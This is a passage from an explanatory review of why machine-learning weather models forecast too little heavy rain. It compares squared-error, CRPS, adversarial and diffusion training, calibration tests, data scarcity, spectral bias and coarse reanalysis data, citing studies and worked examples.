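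| Physical model's error as target, with squared error | Conditional mean, after the correction | 5 mm/h in every cell | Needs a physical forecast, and forecast moderate rain too often over the Yangtze Delta |

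## Second view: one value cannot represent an extreme, so predict a distribution

A network trained on squared error is correct to forecast 5 mm/h in all eight cells. Researchers who hold the second view think the problem comes from requiring a single number as the forecast.

A model trained with a different loss still predicts a single number, such as the median of 0 mm/h or the 0.9 quantile of 40 mm/h instead of the mean of 5 mm/h. A model that predicts the whole distribution, here a one-in-eight chance of 40 mm/h in each cell, lets people who use the forecast choose their own threshold for acting. At this 12.5% chance, someone who closes an underpass when the chance of a cloudburst reaches 10% would close it, while someone who clears a campsite only at 20% would wait.

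In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting shows that single-number forecasts can be badly misleading when nobody has specified what the number should represent. In his simulation, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process behind the price and predicts its true mean, the optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician has by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist's absolute error is slightly lower (0.96 against 0.97). Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance which summary to give or how their forecasts will be scored. He also argues that forecasts of an uncertain future should be probability distributions rather than single numbers.

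Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, apply this reasoning to AI weather models, arguing that muted extremes follow from forecasting the mean. They found that AI models that predict distributions gave well-calibrated probabilities of extreme heat. This reasoning doesn't apply to the extra flattening caused by underfitting, which is a real fault.

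A probability for each cell is still an incomplete forecast, because it doesn't show how storms in different cells are related. In the example, each of the eight cells has a one-in-eight chance of a storm, and there is always exactly one storm. If the cells were independent, the same probabilities would give no storm 34% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. A hydrologist adding up the water flowing into a river needs to know which case applies, so most of the models below produce an ensemble of whole maps.

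### Scoring a distribution with CRPS

The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *y* is the observed rain and *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Lower is better.

The first term is the average distance between the draws and the observation, so it is smaller when the draws are close to what happened. On its own it would be lowest with every draw at the median, which in the eight-cell example means no rain. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so spread lowers the score. If the forecast distribution is correct, the observation behaves like one more draw. The first term then equals, on average, the average distance between two draws, and the expected score is half that distance. Any other distribution has a higher expected score.

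For a single-valued forecast, the second term is zero, so CRPS equals the absolute error. The eight-cell forecasts can therefore go in one table, with the score summed over the cells.

| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| 5 mm/h in every cell | 70 |
| 40 mm/h in one guessed cell | 70 expected |
| No rain anywhere | 40 |
| A one-in-four chance of 40 mm/h in each cell | 40 |
| A one-in-eight chance of 40 mm/h in each cell | 35 |

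In the last row, the cell the storm hits contributes 40 × (7/8)² = 30.6 and each dry cell contributes 40 × (1/8)² = 0.6. A forecast that doubles the probability of a storm scores no better than one that ignores the storm.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial model has two networks. The generator turns recent radar maps and some random numbers into a forecast map. The discriminator assigns a number to each real or generated map. In *IRENE* (Camilletti, Franch and colleagues, 2026), the discriminator has zero loss when it gives real maps at least 1 and generated maps at most −1. The generator's loss falls as its maps receive higher numbers. Training alternates between the two networks.

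The radar archive contains no maps with 5 mm/h in all eight cells, so the discriminator soon learns to give such maps a low number. It accepts a map with 40 mm/h in one cell, and the generator can use different random numbers to place the storm in different cells. An ideal discriminator that also received the input maps would detect a generator that favoured one cell. Real discriminators can fail to detect this, and the ensemble members are then sharp but nearly identical.

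DGMR, the 2021 model from *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, established this approach for rain. It has one discriminator for the spatial pattern and one for how that pattern changes over time.

Lee, Yang and Kim (2025), in *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning*, used an adversarial loss to estimate rain over the Korean Peninsula from ECMWF's physical forecasts. Their U-Net receives 80 weather variables, but not the physical model's own rainfall, and outputs three-hour rain on a 2 km grid. They trained it on radar rainfall from May to October in 2021 to 2023, with a loss that adds the discriminator's output to a mix of absolute and squared error. They tested it on forecasts for June to August 2024, up to three days ahead, and compared it with ECMWF's forecast, three Korean physical forecasts and GraphCast.

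At 50 mm in six hours, the new model performed best and GraphCast worst, although the new model still didn't forecast such rain quite often enough on the first day. At 10 mm, GraphCast performed better than the new model. When convective showers broke out across inland South Korea on 5 August 2024, the new model forecast them as too weak and too small.

Lee and colleagues credit the adversarial loss for the result at 50 mm. They report no version trained without it, so the experiment can't show how much of the result came from the loss and how much from the data. Their network learned from fine-scale radar, whereas GraphCast learned from the much coarser ERA5. The network has no random input and gives one map per forecast. That map may look more like real rain than a least-squares forecast does, but it contains no probabilities.

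### Diffusion

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCast as a diffusion model. In training, GenCast receives a real weather state with random noise added, together with the two states before it, and learns to recover the clean state. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many passes, producing one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. It then feeds this state back in and repeats the process until the forecast reaches 15 days. Starting again with new noise gives another ensemble member.

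Researchers usually train the denoising network on squared error, so each pass predicts a conditional mean. The output still isn't a blur, because the noisy map is now part of the input and narrows the range of possible answers.

Suppose the noisy map has 40 mm/h in one of the eight cells and zero in the others. If the noise has a standard deviation of 40 mm/h, the map is weak evidence of where the storm is, and the best estimate is about 11 mm/h in that cell and 4 in each of the others. With a standard deviation of 20 mm/h, the same map gives about 35 mm/h in that cell and less than 1 in each of the others. As the noise shrinks, a small excess that arose by chance in one cell grows into a full storm. Different starting noise favours different cells, and with an ideal network each cell would get the storm one time in eight.

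The price is computing time, because every forecast step takes many passes through the network.

### Networks that learn directly from CRPS

A newer approach needs only one pass. Alet and colleagues developed it for FGN, the model behind Google's WeatherNext 2. They feed 32 random numbers into layers throughout the network that rescale its internal signals, so each new set of numbers produces a slightly different network and a different forecast. In training, the model makes two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, from the same input. The loss at each location is

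½ × (|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*| − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|).

This is a "fair" estimate of CRPS, meaning that the small number of samples doesn't bias it. It is zero if the observation lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer one. That may look like an invitation to put the forecasts as far apart as possible. But the network can't arrange for one to be high and the other low, because both are independent draws from the same distribution. If it draws a storm in a cell with probability *q*, it incurs a loss only when both forecasts are wrong in the same way. The average loss in the eight-cell example is then

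40 × [⅛ × (1 − *q*)² + ⅞ × *q*²],

which is lowest when *q* is one in eight.

Alet and colleagues tested FGN with a 56-member ensemble, made up of 14 forecasts from each of four separately trained networks. FGN makes a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, although each of its networks is about three times as large and takes twice as many steps.

The loss is computed separately at each location, so it would be just as low if storms appeared in the eight cells independently. FGN avoids this mainly by applying the same 32 numbers everywhere on the globe, which pushes the network toward changes that are consistent across the map.

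ECMWF's version, introduced in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), uses separate random numbers at each point of the network's internal grid. Under the fair score, if one of two forecasts matches the observation exactly, the other can take any value without raising the loss. This could matter especially for rain, since a dry forecast often matches a dry observation exactly. To correct this, Lang and colleagues mix 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one, which always penalises the stray forecast. Their ten-day wind forecasts show no visible blurring, while those of the AIFS trained on squared error lose small-scale detail.

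Rain is harder to predict at radar resolution. Camilletti and colleagues trained a network to forecast the next two hours from 30 minutes of Italian radar maps at 1 km resolution, once with the almost fair CRPS and once with an added discriminator. Both versions produced ten-member ensembles. At two hours, their CRPS was 0.548 and 0.549 mm/h, against about 0.64 for STEPS, a traditional method that moves the radar echoes along and adds random perturbations.

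The two versions produced very different maps. By two hours, the version trained only on CRPS had about 6% of the observed variance in features around 16 km across. The adversarial version had about ten times the observed variance at 4 km. In a storm over the Ligurian Sea in November 2025, the CRPS-only version smoothed the intense core into a single blob, while the adversarial version broke it into speckles.

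Camilletti and colleagues attribute the blur to scoring each pixel separately and to a small penalty for changes between successive maps. Scoring by pixel can't be the whole reason, because a perfect network trained on CRPS alone would not blur. The lowest possible CRPS requires the correct distribution in every pixel, including its peaks. The near-tie in CRPS suggests that a network can lose most of its fine detail with little change in the score. The paper reports no scores at heavy-rain thresholds, so it isn't clear which version would give better warnings.

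### Adding probabilities to an existing forecast

A forecaster can also keep a deterministic model and use its record to estimate the distribution of outcomes that follows each forecast. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that needs only an archive of past forecasts and outcomes. It assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of exceeding any given amount.

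An archive might hold five forecasts, of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 mm, with more than 20 mm falling after the forecasts of 4, 8 and 10 mm. Marking each forecast 1 if more than 20 mm fell and 0 if not gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The drop from 1 to 0 between the forecasts of 4 and 6 mm breaks the assumption, so EasyUQ averages those two values and gets 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. A new forecast of 5 mm then gives a 50% chance of more than 20 mm, and a forecast of 3 mm, by interpolation, gives 25%. Repeating this for every rainfall amount in the archive gives the full distribution for each forecast. Of all the distributions that satisfy the assumption, these have the lowest CRPS on the archive.

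If the eight-cell situation occurred often enough, 40 mm/h would follow a forecast of 5 mm/h one time in eight in the archive, and EasyUQ would recover exactly that distribution from the blurred forecast. EasyUQ uses only the order of the past forecasts, so stretching them all to restore their spread would not change the distributions.

Walz and colleagues tested EasyUQ on daily rain at Frankfurt airport, using 2007 to 2014 as the archive and 2015 and 2016 as the test period. One day ahead, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast had a CRPS of 1.125 mm. EasyUQ reduced this to 0.732, slightly better than the 0.752 of ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. Much of that small advantage arises because the ensemble is gridded but was scored at a single station, while EasyUQ is fitted to that station's local climate in the archive. By day five the ensemble scored better, with 0.981 against 1.001 for EasyUQ.

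The basic method gives probability only to amounts already in its archive, so it cannot forecast more rain than fell on the wettest day in that archive. It also treats all forecasts of 10 mm alike, whether they come from a steady front or a possible thunderstorm. And it works on one location at a time, so it doesn't produce rain maps.

### One member, the average or a count

Individual maps from a generative model should have larger squared errors than a least-squares forecast, although this is a common objection to such models. Given the input, a perfect ensemble member and the real rain are two independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance *V*, the expected squared difference between them is 2*V*, while the conditional mean has an expected squared error of *V*. In the eight-cell example, the guessed storm scores 2,800 and the blur 1,400. Ranking single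 members by squared error therefore penalises them for varying as much as real rain does.

Averaging *M* members lowers the expected error to *V* × (1 + 1/*M*), or 1,540 in the example with ten members. But it also blurs the forecast again, because the average of many possible maps is close to 5 mm/h in every cell. A forecaster who publishes only the ensemble average therefore gains little for heavy rain. Counting the members that exceed a threshold in each cell avoids the blur.

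Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting*, compared ways of using an ensemble over Korea. They added a diffusion model to exPreCast, a deterministic nowcasting network, and generated 30 members. When heavy rain struck Seoul on 11 July 2023, exPreCast put the rain band too far south, but some members moved it north over the city. Averaging all 30 members weakened the peaks, while mapping where at least 30% of members exceeded each rain rate preserved them.

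They also scored one-hour-ahead forecasts of two 48-hour events in 2023, a monsoon storm and Typhoon Khanun, at a threshold of 10 mm/h. The ensemble counts as forecasting rain that heavy wherever at least 30% of its members do. Precision and frequency bias in the table follow from the reported CSI and recall.

| Event | Forecast | CSI | Recall | Precision | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
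| Monsoon storm | exPreCast | 0.210 | 0.251 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Monsoon storm | 30-member ensemble | 0.351 | 0.585 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| Typhoon Khanun | exPreCast | 0.157 | 0.179 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Typhoon Khanun | 30-member ensemble | 0.295 | 0.483 | 0.43 | 1.12 |

The ensemble detected more than twice as much of the heavy rain, but a larger share of its warnings were wrong. Park and colleagues stress that it gave new false alarms on less than 1% of the pixels that exPreCast had correctly left clear. That percentage looks small partly because clear pixels far outnumber those with heavy rain.

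Some of the gain probably didn't require an ensemble. A forecast from exPreCast had to reach 10 mm/h to count as a warning, and a lower cut-off would also have raised its recall. But the diffusion model also corrected exPreCast's mistakes. Over the whole of 2023, local differences between the ensemble average and exPreCast amounted to about 40% of the total forecast rain, although the total changed by only 4%. These differences were not just random detail, because that would have averaged out.

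### Do the probabilities hold for heavy rain?

A generator that put the storm in the same cell every time would produce convincing maps, but its CRPS would be 70, twice that of a forecast with the correct probabilities. A generator that produces sharp maps therefore still needs a separate test of calibration.

One test ranks each observation among the ensemble members. With ten members there are eleven possible ranks, and in a calibrated ensemble each occurs equally often. In Italy, the networks that Camilletti and colleagues trained came close to this. They also ran DGMR with its original UK training, but its members were too alike, so the observation fell outside their range far too often. Its heavy rain also faded after about 40 minutes. Because DGMR was trained in one country and tested in another, these results don't count against adversarial training in general. The rank test also pooled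 all rain rates, so the Italian networks' nearly even ranks don't prove much about cloudbursts.

Another test checks whether the ensemble's spread is about equal to the error of its mean. *StormDiT* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.96 for a generative nowcasting model on the 200 strongest events in a US storm dataset, and a CRPS 10–15% lower than the baseline's. Even for these storms, the ratio is averaged over whole maps, so it can hide errors in the probability of the highest rain rates.

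The most direct way to check probability forecasts is to collect all those that gave a certain probability of heavy rain and see how often it fell. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) does this for HRRRCast, a diffusion model from the US weather agency NOAA, and for HREF, the agency's ensemble of several physical models, from late July to early October 2026. For at least 25.4 mm of rain in three hours, HRRRCast's probabilities had a smaller error than HREF's at every lead time the two systems share. Among the forecasts with the highest probabilities, that much rain fell about 39% of the time for HRRRCast and only 16% for HREF.

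At lighter thresholds, HREF was better calibrated. HRRRCast's ensemble was also too narrow overall, with a spread far smaller than its error, and it forecast too little rain on average. It is unclear whether diffusion produced the result at 25.4 mm, because Carpenter and colleagues also weighted heavy rain up to three times as much in the training loss. The comparison covers only two and a half months.

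### How little the far tail counts

A model trained on CRPS can predict the rarest events badly with almost no effect on its score. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, write the CRPS as a sum over all rain thresholds of the squared error in the probability of exceeding each one. Every millimetre has the same weight. At very high thresholds, the forecast and true probabilities are both nearly always close to zero, so the errors there add little to the sum.

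Suppose a cloudburst brings *a* mm with probability *p*, and otherwise no rain falls. The correct distribution has an expected CRPS of *a* × *p* × (1 − *p*). A forecast that ignores the cloudburst and predicts no rain has an expected CRPS of *a* × *p*. Ignoring the one-in-eight storm raises the score by 14%, from 35 to 40. Ignoring a one-in-a-hundred cloudburst raises it by only 1%.

The correct probability still has the lowest expected score, so a perfect network would learn it. A real network has limited data and may lower its score more by improving its many forecasts of light rain than its few forecasts of heavy rain. Researchers can shift the emphasis toward heavy rain with a threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the sum that covers rainfall above a chosen amount.

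Carpenter and colleagues also trained a version of their model on CRPS, without diffusion. For most weather variables, its ensemble spread matched its error better than HRRRCast's did, but the ensemble was still too narrow for rain and radar echoes.

An ensemble can also miss extremes because it has too few members. Even if the model has learned the correct probability, a 50-member ensemble will contain no instance of a one-in-a-hundred event 60% of the time. Generative models make larger ensembles practical. The diffusion model of Park and colleagues takes 3.4 seconds per member for a one-hour forecast on one graphics processor.

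Adding ensemble members can't correct a probability that the network has learned badly. *Scale-Recursive Rectified Flows for Few-Step Precipitation Ensembles* (2026) changed how a generative model uses its few passes. The change improved CRPS and CSI across several training runs that differed only in their random starting values, but skill at heavy rain varied from run to run.

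## Third view: scarce events, coarse data and slow learning of detail are to blame

A loss function has a best possible forecast, but a trained network only approaches it. The training archive holds few cloudbursts, the network learns some patterns sooner than others, and the rain maps it learns from may already lack the heaviest rain. Researchers who hold the third view think these limitations explain much of the missing rain. Changing the loss can't supply cloudbursts that are missing from the data, though it can give the recorded ones more influence.

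This view is hard to test on its own, because researchers who obtain better data usually change the grid, the network or the loss at the same time.

### Too few storms

In the Hong Kong radar archive, 0.42% of pixels reached 30 mm/h. On a map of 500 by 500 pixels that would be about 1,000 pixels, but they may all belong to one storm and so give the network only one weather situation to learn from. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *A regional high resolution AI weather model*, note that 85% of the year-to-year variation in California's precipitation is linked to the wettest 5% of days. They trained their model on eight years of fine-scale data, which contain only about 150 such days.

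Suppose one in a hundred situations like today's brings a cloudburst, and an archive holds 100 such situations. The chance that none of them brought a cloudburst is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The network then has no evidence from these cases that a cloudburst is possible. If it is trained with squared error, cloudbursts add nothing to the mean it forecasts. If it is trained with CRPS, it gives them a probability of zero. Giving storms a larger weight doesn't help, because these cases contain no cloudburst to weight. There is also a 26% chance that the archive holds two or more cloudbursts, which would lead the network to estimate at least twice the true risk.

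The typical error in a probability *p* estimated from *n* independent cases is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*].

Here the typical error is one percentage point, as large as the probability itself. Reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases. But the errors go in both directions and cancel on average, so scarcity alone makes forecasts of heavy rain erratic, not consistently too low.

A network that fills gaps in its data with similar cases can consistently underestimate rain. Suppose rain increases by 10 mm with each step up in atmospheric moisture, while the number of past cases halves. If a network averages each case with those one step drier and one step moister, it weights them 4:2:1, because drier cases are more common, and its estimate is 4.3 mm too low. For the moistest cases in the archive, which have no moister cases to average with, the estimate is 6.7 mm too low. Real networks don't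 average this crudely, and one that learned the upward trend would avoid the error. But common safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early, also make a network's response smoother.

Oversampling means showing the network some examples more often than others. Researchers can even out the ratio to 1:1:1 by choosing which examples to repeat according to the input, here the moisture. The shortfall then disappears in the middle of the range and shrinks from 6.7 to 5 mm at the top. Choosing by input doesn't change the conditional mean, so the network has the same target as before but gets closer to it.

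Choosing training examples by how hard it rained is riskier, because it raises the forecasts just as a weighted loss does. If the network outputs probabilities, researchers can undo the increase. With seven copies of each storm in the eight-cell example, the network learns a 50% chance of a storm in each cell, or odds of 1 to 1. Dividing the odds by seven gives 1 to 7, the correct one-in-eight chance.

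Neither method adds new storms, and a network that sees the same few storms repeatedly may memorise them. Researchers can create variants by mirroring or rotating rain maps, but this can mislead the network near mountains, where a mirrored map may put the heavy rain on the sheltered side. They can also simulate additional storms with a physical model, but the network then learns that model's version of storms, including its errors.

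Pre-training uses a large archive to prepare a network for a small one. Baño-Medina and colleagues first trained their network on global ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020, then adapted it to the fine-scale data. Pre-training took about 13,000 of the 16,600 hours of processor time, and they think it might be unnecessary with a fine-scale archive of about 30 years. A network can learn how weather systems move and develop from pre-training, but it has to learn about intense rain cores from the smaller archive because ERA5 lacks them.

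### Why training fits broad patterns first

Any rain map is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span a continent to fine ones that span a few grid cells. Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the broad waves first. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, which goes back to studies by Xu, Rahaman and their colleagues. Researchers train a simple network on squared error and, at intervals, split the remaining error into waves. The broad waves shrink much faster than the fine ones, some of which may remain after the loss has almost stopped falling.

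The mathematics is simplest for a linear network. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained networks to solve the Poisson equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature along a rod from the heat supplied at each point. Let *e* be the network's error in how it responds to one wave pattern, and σ² the variance of that pattern in the training inputs. The pattern contributes ½σ²*e*² to the loss, and the slope of this with respect to *e* is σ²*e*. Gradient descent reduces the error at a rate proportional to the slope, so after training time *t* the error is

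*e*(*t*) = *e*(0) × exp(−σ²*t*).

Patterns that vary a lot in the data are therefore learned quickly. In one experiment, the variance fell with the fourth power of fineness, so a pattern twice as fine had one-sixteenth of the variance. By the time the error in the broadest pattern has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error in the pattern twice as fine is still at 75%, and the error in one ten times as fine has hardly changed. When all patterns had the same variance, the linear network learned them all at the same rate, so its bias toward broad patterns came from the data rather than from the network itself.

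Ainslie and colleagues instead found that in dense networks, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the error was about the same size at every scale and fell at the same pace, except for the broadest patterns. Fine patterns are weak in the true solution, so the same error is larger relative to them. An error of 1 is 1% of the height of a wave of height 100, but 100% of the height of a wave of height 1. A plot of relative error therefore looks like spectral bias, although the network learned these scales at the same pace.

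The trained dense networks put too much variation into the finest patterns, so this kind of error doesn't produce a blurred map either. Networks that operate directly on waves, such as the Fourier neural operators behind the original FourCastNet, did learn the broad patterns faster when the data had little fine variation. These results are for a one-dimensional equation, so they can't show which behaviour a U-Net or GraphCast has when it learns rain. But they do show that a large relative error in fine detail isn't proof of slow learning.

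Predicting a distribution doesn't remove the problem. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) used a method related to diffusion to train a small generative network on images that combined one broad pattern with one fine pattern. The network soon produced the broad pattern but never produced the fine one during training.

### Two kinds of blur

Spectral bias and the double penalty can both produce smooth rain maps, but more training can remove only the blur from spectral bias. Because the network learns fine detail slowly, it can blur even a storm whose position is certain. If the input shows exactly which of the eight cells will get 40 mm/h, the best forecast puts all the rain in that cell, but a partly trained network may still spread it over several.

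The effects also combine. Subich and colleagues tracked a coarse version of GraphCast through training and measured its temperature forecasts for waves about 400 km long. They compared the waves' amplitude, relative to that of the real waves, with their coherence, the correlation between forecast and real waves. After a brief adjustment, amplitude and coherence stayed close to each other. The network first smoothed the waves heavily, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them.

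The earlier formula for squared error also applies at each scale. For waves whose forecast amplitude is *a* and real amplitude is *b*, it becomes

(*a* − *b*)² + 2*ab*(1 − coherence),

which is lowest when *a*/*b* equals the coherence. Slow learning keeps the coherence low, and squared error turns low coherence into blur.

To stop this, Subich and colleagues changed the second term:

(*a* − *b*)² + 2 × max(*a*², *b*²) × (1 − coherence).

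If the real amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.7, reducing the forecast amplitude from 1 to 0.7 lowers the ordinary squared error from 0.60 to 0.51 but raises the new loss from 0.60 to 0.69. The network can no longer improve its score by weakening waves it predicts poorly. The new loss adds up these terms over all scales, so excess variation at broad scales can't offset missing detail at fine ones.

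They then retrained the standard version of GraphCast with this loss. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy in waves of about 1,250 km, and more than that in shorter waves. Retraining left only slight smoothing at intermediate scales, but it made waves shorter than about 160 km too strong in long forecasts. Tropical cyclones were no longer weaker than in the ECMWF training data, but their position errors were about the same as before.

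Retraining took 26 days of processor time, while models of similar size take about a year to train from scratch. Such a short retraining restored the detail, which suggests that GraphCast could already produce it and that squared error had suppressed it. This fits the first view better than the third. Restoring the cyclones' strength also didn't require better knowledge of where they would be, which supports the first view too. But these main results are for wind, temperature and pressure. Rain is patchier and more of its variation is at fine scales, so the same loss may not work as well for it.

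A loss that targets fine scales doesn't guarantee sharp forecasts. Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, was trained partly with a loss that compares the strength of fine waves but ignores their position. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) still found that NeuralGCM's forecasts blurred progressively, as GraphCast's did. One would expect blur to grow with lead time as uncertainty increases. But these models also feed each forecast back in as input, so an initial loss of detail can grow.

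### Rain maps that are already too smooth

A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still forecast too little heavy rain, because ERA5 itself has too little. One reason is its grid of about 31 km. *FourCastNet 3* points out that ERA5's atmospheric fields contain waves only up to degree 639, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 63 km. A thunderstorm core is much smaller. If 100 mm/h falls on a square 5 km wide and the rest of a 25 km grid cell stays dry, the cell's average is 4 mm/h.

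That average can be correct for the cell and still be too low to warn people under the storm. It can also be wrong, because the physical model behind ERA5 has to approximate showers too small for its grid.

A smooth target makes the flattening from squared error much worse. In the earlier bell-curve example, a forecast with 70% of the observed standard deviation reached the 1-in-100 level 22 times less often than the observations. Suppose the training data have only 80% of the real standard deviation, which alone makes such events 5.5 times too rare. A network that reproduces 70% of their standard deviation then has only 56% of the real one. It reaches the 1-in-100 level about 600 times less often than real weather does, far more than the factor of 121 from multiplying the two separate effects. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why two modest losses of variation can together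 remove nearly all the extremes.

The obvious remedy is finer data. Baño-Medina and colleagues built a model with a 6 km grid over the North Pacific and much of North America and a 31 km grid elsewhere. Its fine-scale training data come from a regional reanalysis made with WRF, a widely used physical model. They compared it with a 31 km AI model of similar design, ECMWF's physical model on a grid of about 25 km, and West-WRF, a 9 km physical model tuned for the region. They tested the models over three winters in the western United States, from 2020–21 to 2022–23, against daily precipitation mapped to a 4 km grid.

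The 31 km AI model and ECMWF's model both had too little precipitation above 20 mm a day, with larger shortfalls above 40 mm. They also had too many wet days almost everywhere. The 6 km AI model and West-WRF had little or no shortfall up to the 99th percentile of wet-day amounts. Above about 150 mm, the 6 km AI model fell short, while West-WRF still matched the observations two days ahead. All the models underestimated the highest amounts more as lead time increased.

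The finer AI model still used squared error as its loss, which is good evidence that a model can recover much of the missing precipitation without a new kind of loss. But the two AI models differed in more than their grids.

| | 31 km AI model | 6 km AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the region | ERA5 | ERA5 and the 6 km regional reanalysis |
| Region's share of the loss | In proportion to its area | 25% |
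| Longest chain of six-hour forecasts in training | 12 steps | 8 steps |

Any of these could have affected the result. Longer chains tend to smooth the output, as they did in GraphCast, so the shorter ones may account for some of the 6 km model's sharpness. The comparison also used a 4 km grid, where even a perfect 31 km average can't match a local peak. ECMWF's model wasn't trained on a loss but had a similar shortfall, which suggests that the grid matters. Averaging the 6 km model's output over 31 km cells before comparing the two would show how much of its advantage remains.

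More than three days ahead, the 6 km AI model had a higher root-mean-square error than the 31 km one, as expected from the double penalty. On the fractions skill score, which tolerates small position errors, the 6 km model did better than the 31 km model and ECMWF's model at the 20 mm a day threshold. West-WRF scored higher than the 6 km model when the score's window was wider than about 280 km for forecasts two days ahead, or 160 km for forecasts four days ahead.

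Other projects change even more factors at once. Dandan Chen (2026), in *Bridging Global AI Models and Local Extremes*, attributes GraphCast's weak rain to both ERA5 and squared error. Chen's correction network was trained on Chinese precipitation analyses with a grid four times as fine in each direction, using a loss that combines weighted squared error with a score for overlapping rain areas. In southern China, it doubled GraphCast's CSI for rain of at least 10 mm, six hours ahead. But the network also received recent rainfall maps as input, and for the first 12 hours it mainly extrapolated their patterns. The better data, the different loss and the rainfall maps could each account for part of the gain.

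A finer grid doesn't guarantee a better forecast. *Development and Evaluation of a 1.5 km CorrDiff Downscaling System* (Hee Choon Lee, 2026) used a regression network followed by a diffusion model to produce detailed maps of temperature and wind over Korea. The diffusion stage made the maps more varied and captured more of the hottest temperatures, but it raised the average error and lowered the spatial correlation. Lee didn't test rain, for which misplaced detail could be a bigger problem.

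### Rain that mountains add

When moist wind meets a mountain range, the air rises and cools, and more of its water falls as rain. A coarse grid smooths the mountains, which weakens this effect. A network trained on coarse data may therefore bring the right amount of moisture to the mountains but produce too little rain there.

Hong and colleagues tested this in South Korea, in a study published in *Theoretical and Applied Climatology* in September 2026. According to Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026), they ran GraphCast and WRF for ten of the wettest days of summer 2020 and compared the results with 549 rain gauges. GraphCast's rain pattern had a median correlation of about 0.54 with the gauges, compared with 0.46 for WRF on a similar grid. But GraphCast missed observed 24-hour peaks above 100 mm on eight of the ten days.

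The Sobaek Mountains in the south of the country help explain this. Southwesterly winds carry moist air into them, and on these days gauges in the area affected by the terrain recorded about 20 mm more rain than gauges in a comparison area at a similar latitude. The table shows how much of this extra rain each model produced.

| Source | Extra rain near the mountains (mm in 24 hours) |
|---|---|
| Rain gauges | about 20 |
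| GraphCast, 25 km grid | about 8 |
| WRF, 27 km grid | about 14 |
| WRF, 9 km grid | about 12 |
| WRF, 3 km grid | about 18 |

GraphCast carried only about 3% less water vapour through the comparison area than the 27 km version of WRF, but its air rose more weakly over the mountains. The grid doesn't fully explain the gap in rainfall either. When Hong and colleagues averaged the finer WRF runs onto a 27 km grid, the runs still had about 64 to 88% of the observed extra rain, compared with about 42% for GraphCast. Refining WRF's grid from 27 to 9 km even reduced the extra rain slightly.

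Uncertainty about a storm's position also explains this shortfall poorly. Mountains are fixed, so a model trained with least squares can learn that rain is heavier there. Spreading a storm over neighbouring cells would lower its peak but leave most of the difference in rainfall between two large areas. The missed 100 mm peaks are weaker evidence, because squared error alone could flatten them.

The test still can't separate the effect of the physics from that of the training. Hong and colleagues chose days that turned out very wet, and even an ideal least-squares forecast is too low on average for such days. GraphCast may also have learned a weak terrain effect from ERA5, which would put the fault in the data. Comparing ERA5's extra rain with GraphCast's on the same days would help show whether it did. As Breeze in Busan notes, the WRF figures average 27 versions of the model's physics, while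 GraphCast's come from a single run, and WRF started earlier.

A regional physics-based model doesn't necessarily predict enough rain. In *Physics vs. AI in Weather Prediction*, ur Rehman and Teferle (2026) compared a 12 km version of WRF with three AI models over Luxembourg and its surroundings, in month-long periods around the floods of 2016, 2018 and 2021. Each AI forecast covered only six hours. The frequency bias in the table is calculated from the recall and false alarm ratio they report for six-hour totals of at least 1 mm.

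| Model | Frequency bias at 1 mm | Average error (mm in six hours) |
|---|---|---|
| WRF, with local observations | 1.1 | −0.83 |
| GraphCast | 1.3 | −0.96 |
| FuXi | 1.6 | −1.07 |
| AIFS | 1.8 | −0.55 |

All four models forecast wet periods too often and still produced too little rain in total, so they must have under-predicted the heavier amounts. WRF had a larger overall shortfall than AIFS, but it was the only model to reproduce the regional pattern of rain measured by radar in the July 2021 flood. Its finer grid, its physics and the local observations it took in every six hours could all have contributed.

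Some researchers therefore use AI for the large-scale weather and a physical model for the local rain. Wang (2026), in *Improving forecasts of extreme rainfall induced by landfalling typhoon Bebinca (2024)*, ran the physical model WRF with input from the AI models FuXi, Pangu-Weather and FengWu. This adds the missing local physics without retraining the networks, but it is much slower than running them alone.

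The Korea Meteorological Administration has run GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet since 2024. Its researchers report in *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models* (Shin, Choi and Park, 2026) that AI models tend to underestimate heavy summer rain, and they call for corrections to the output. They give no rainfall figures, so the size of the problem in daily use is unclear.

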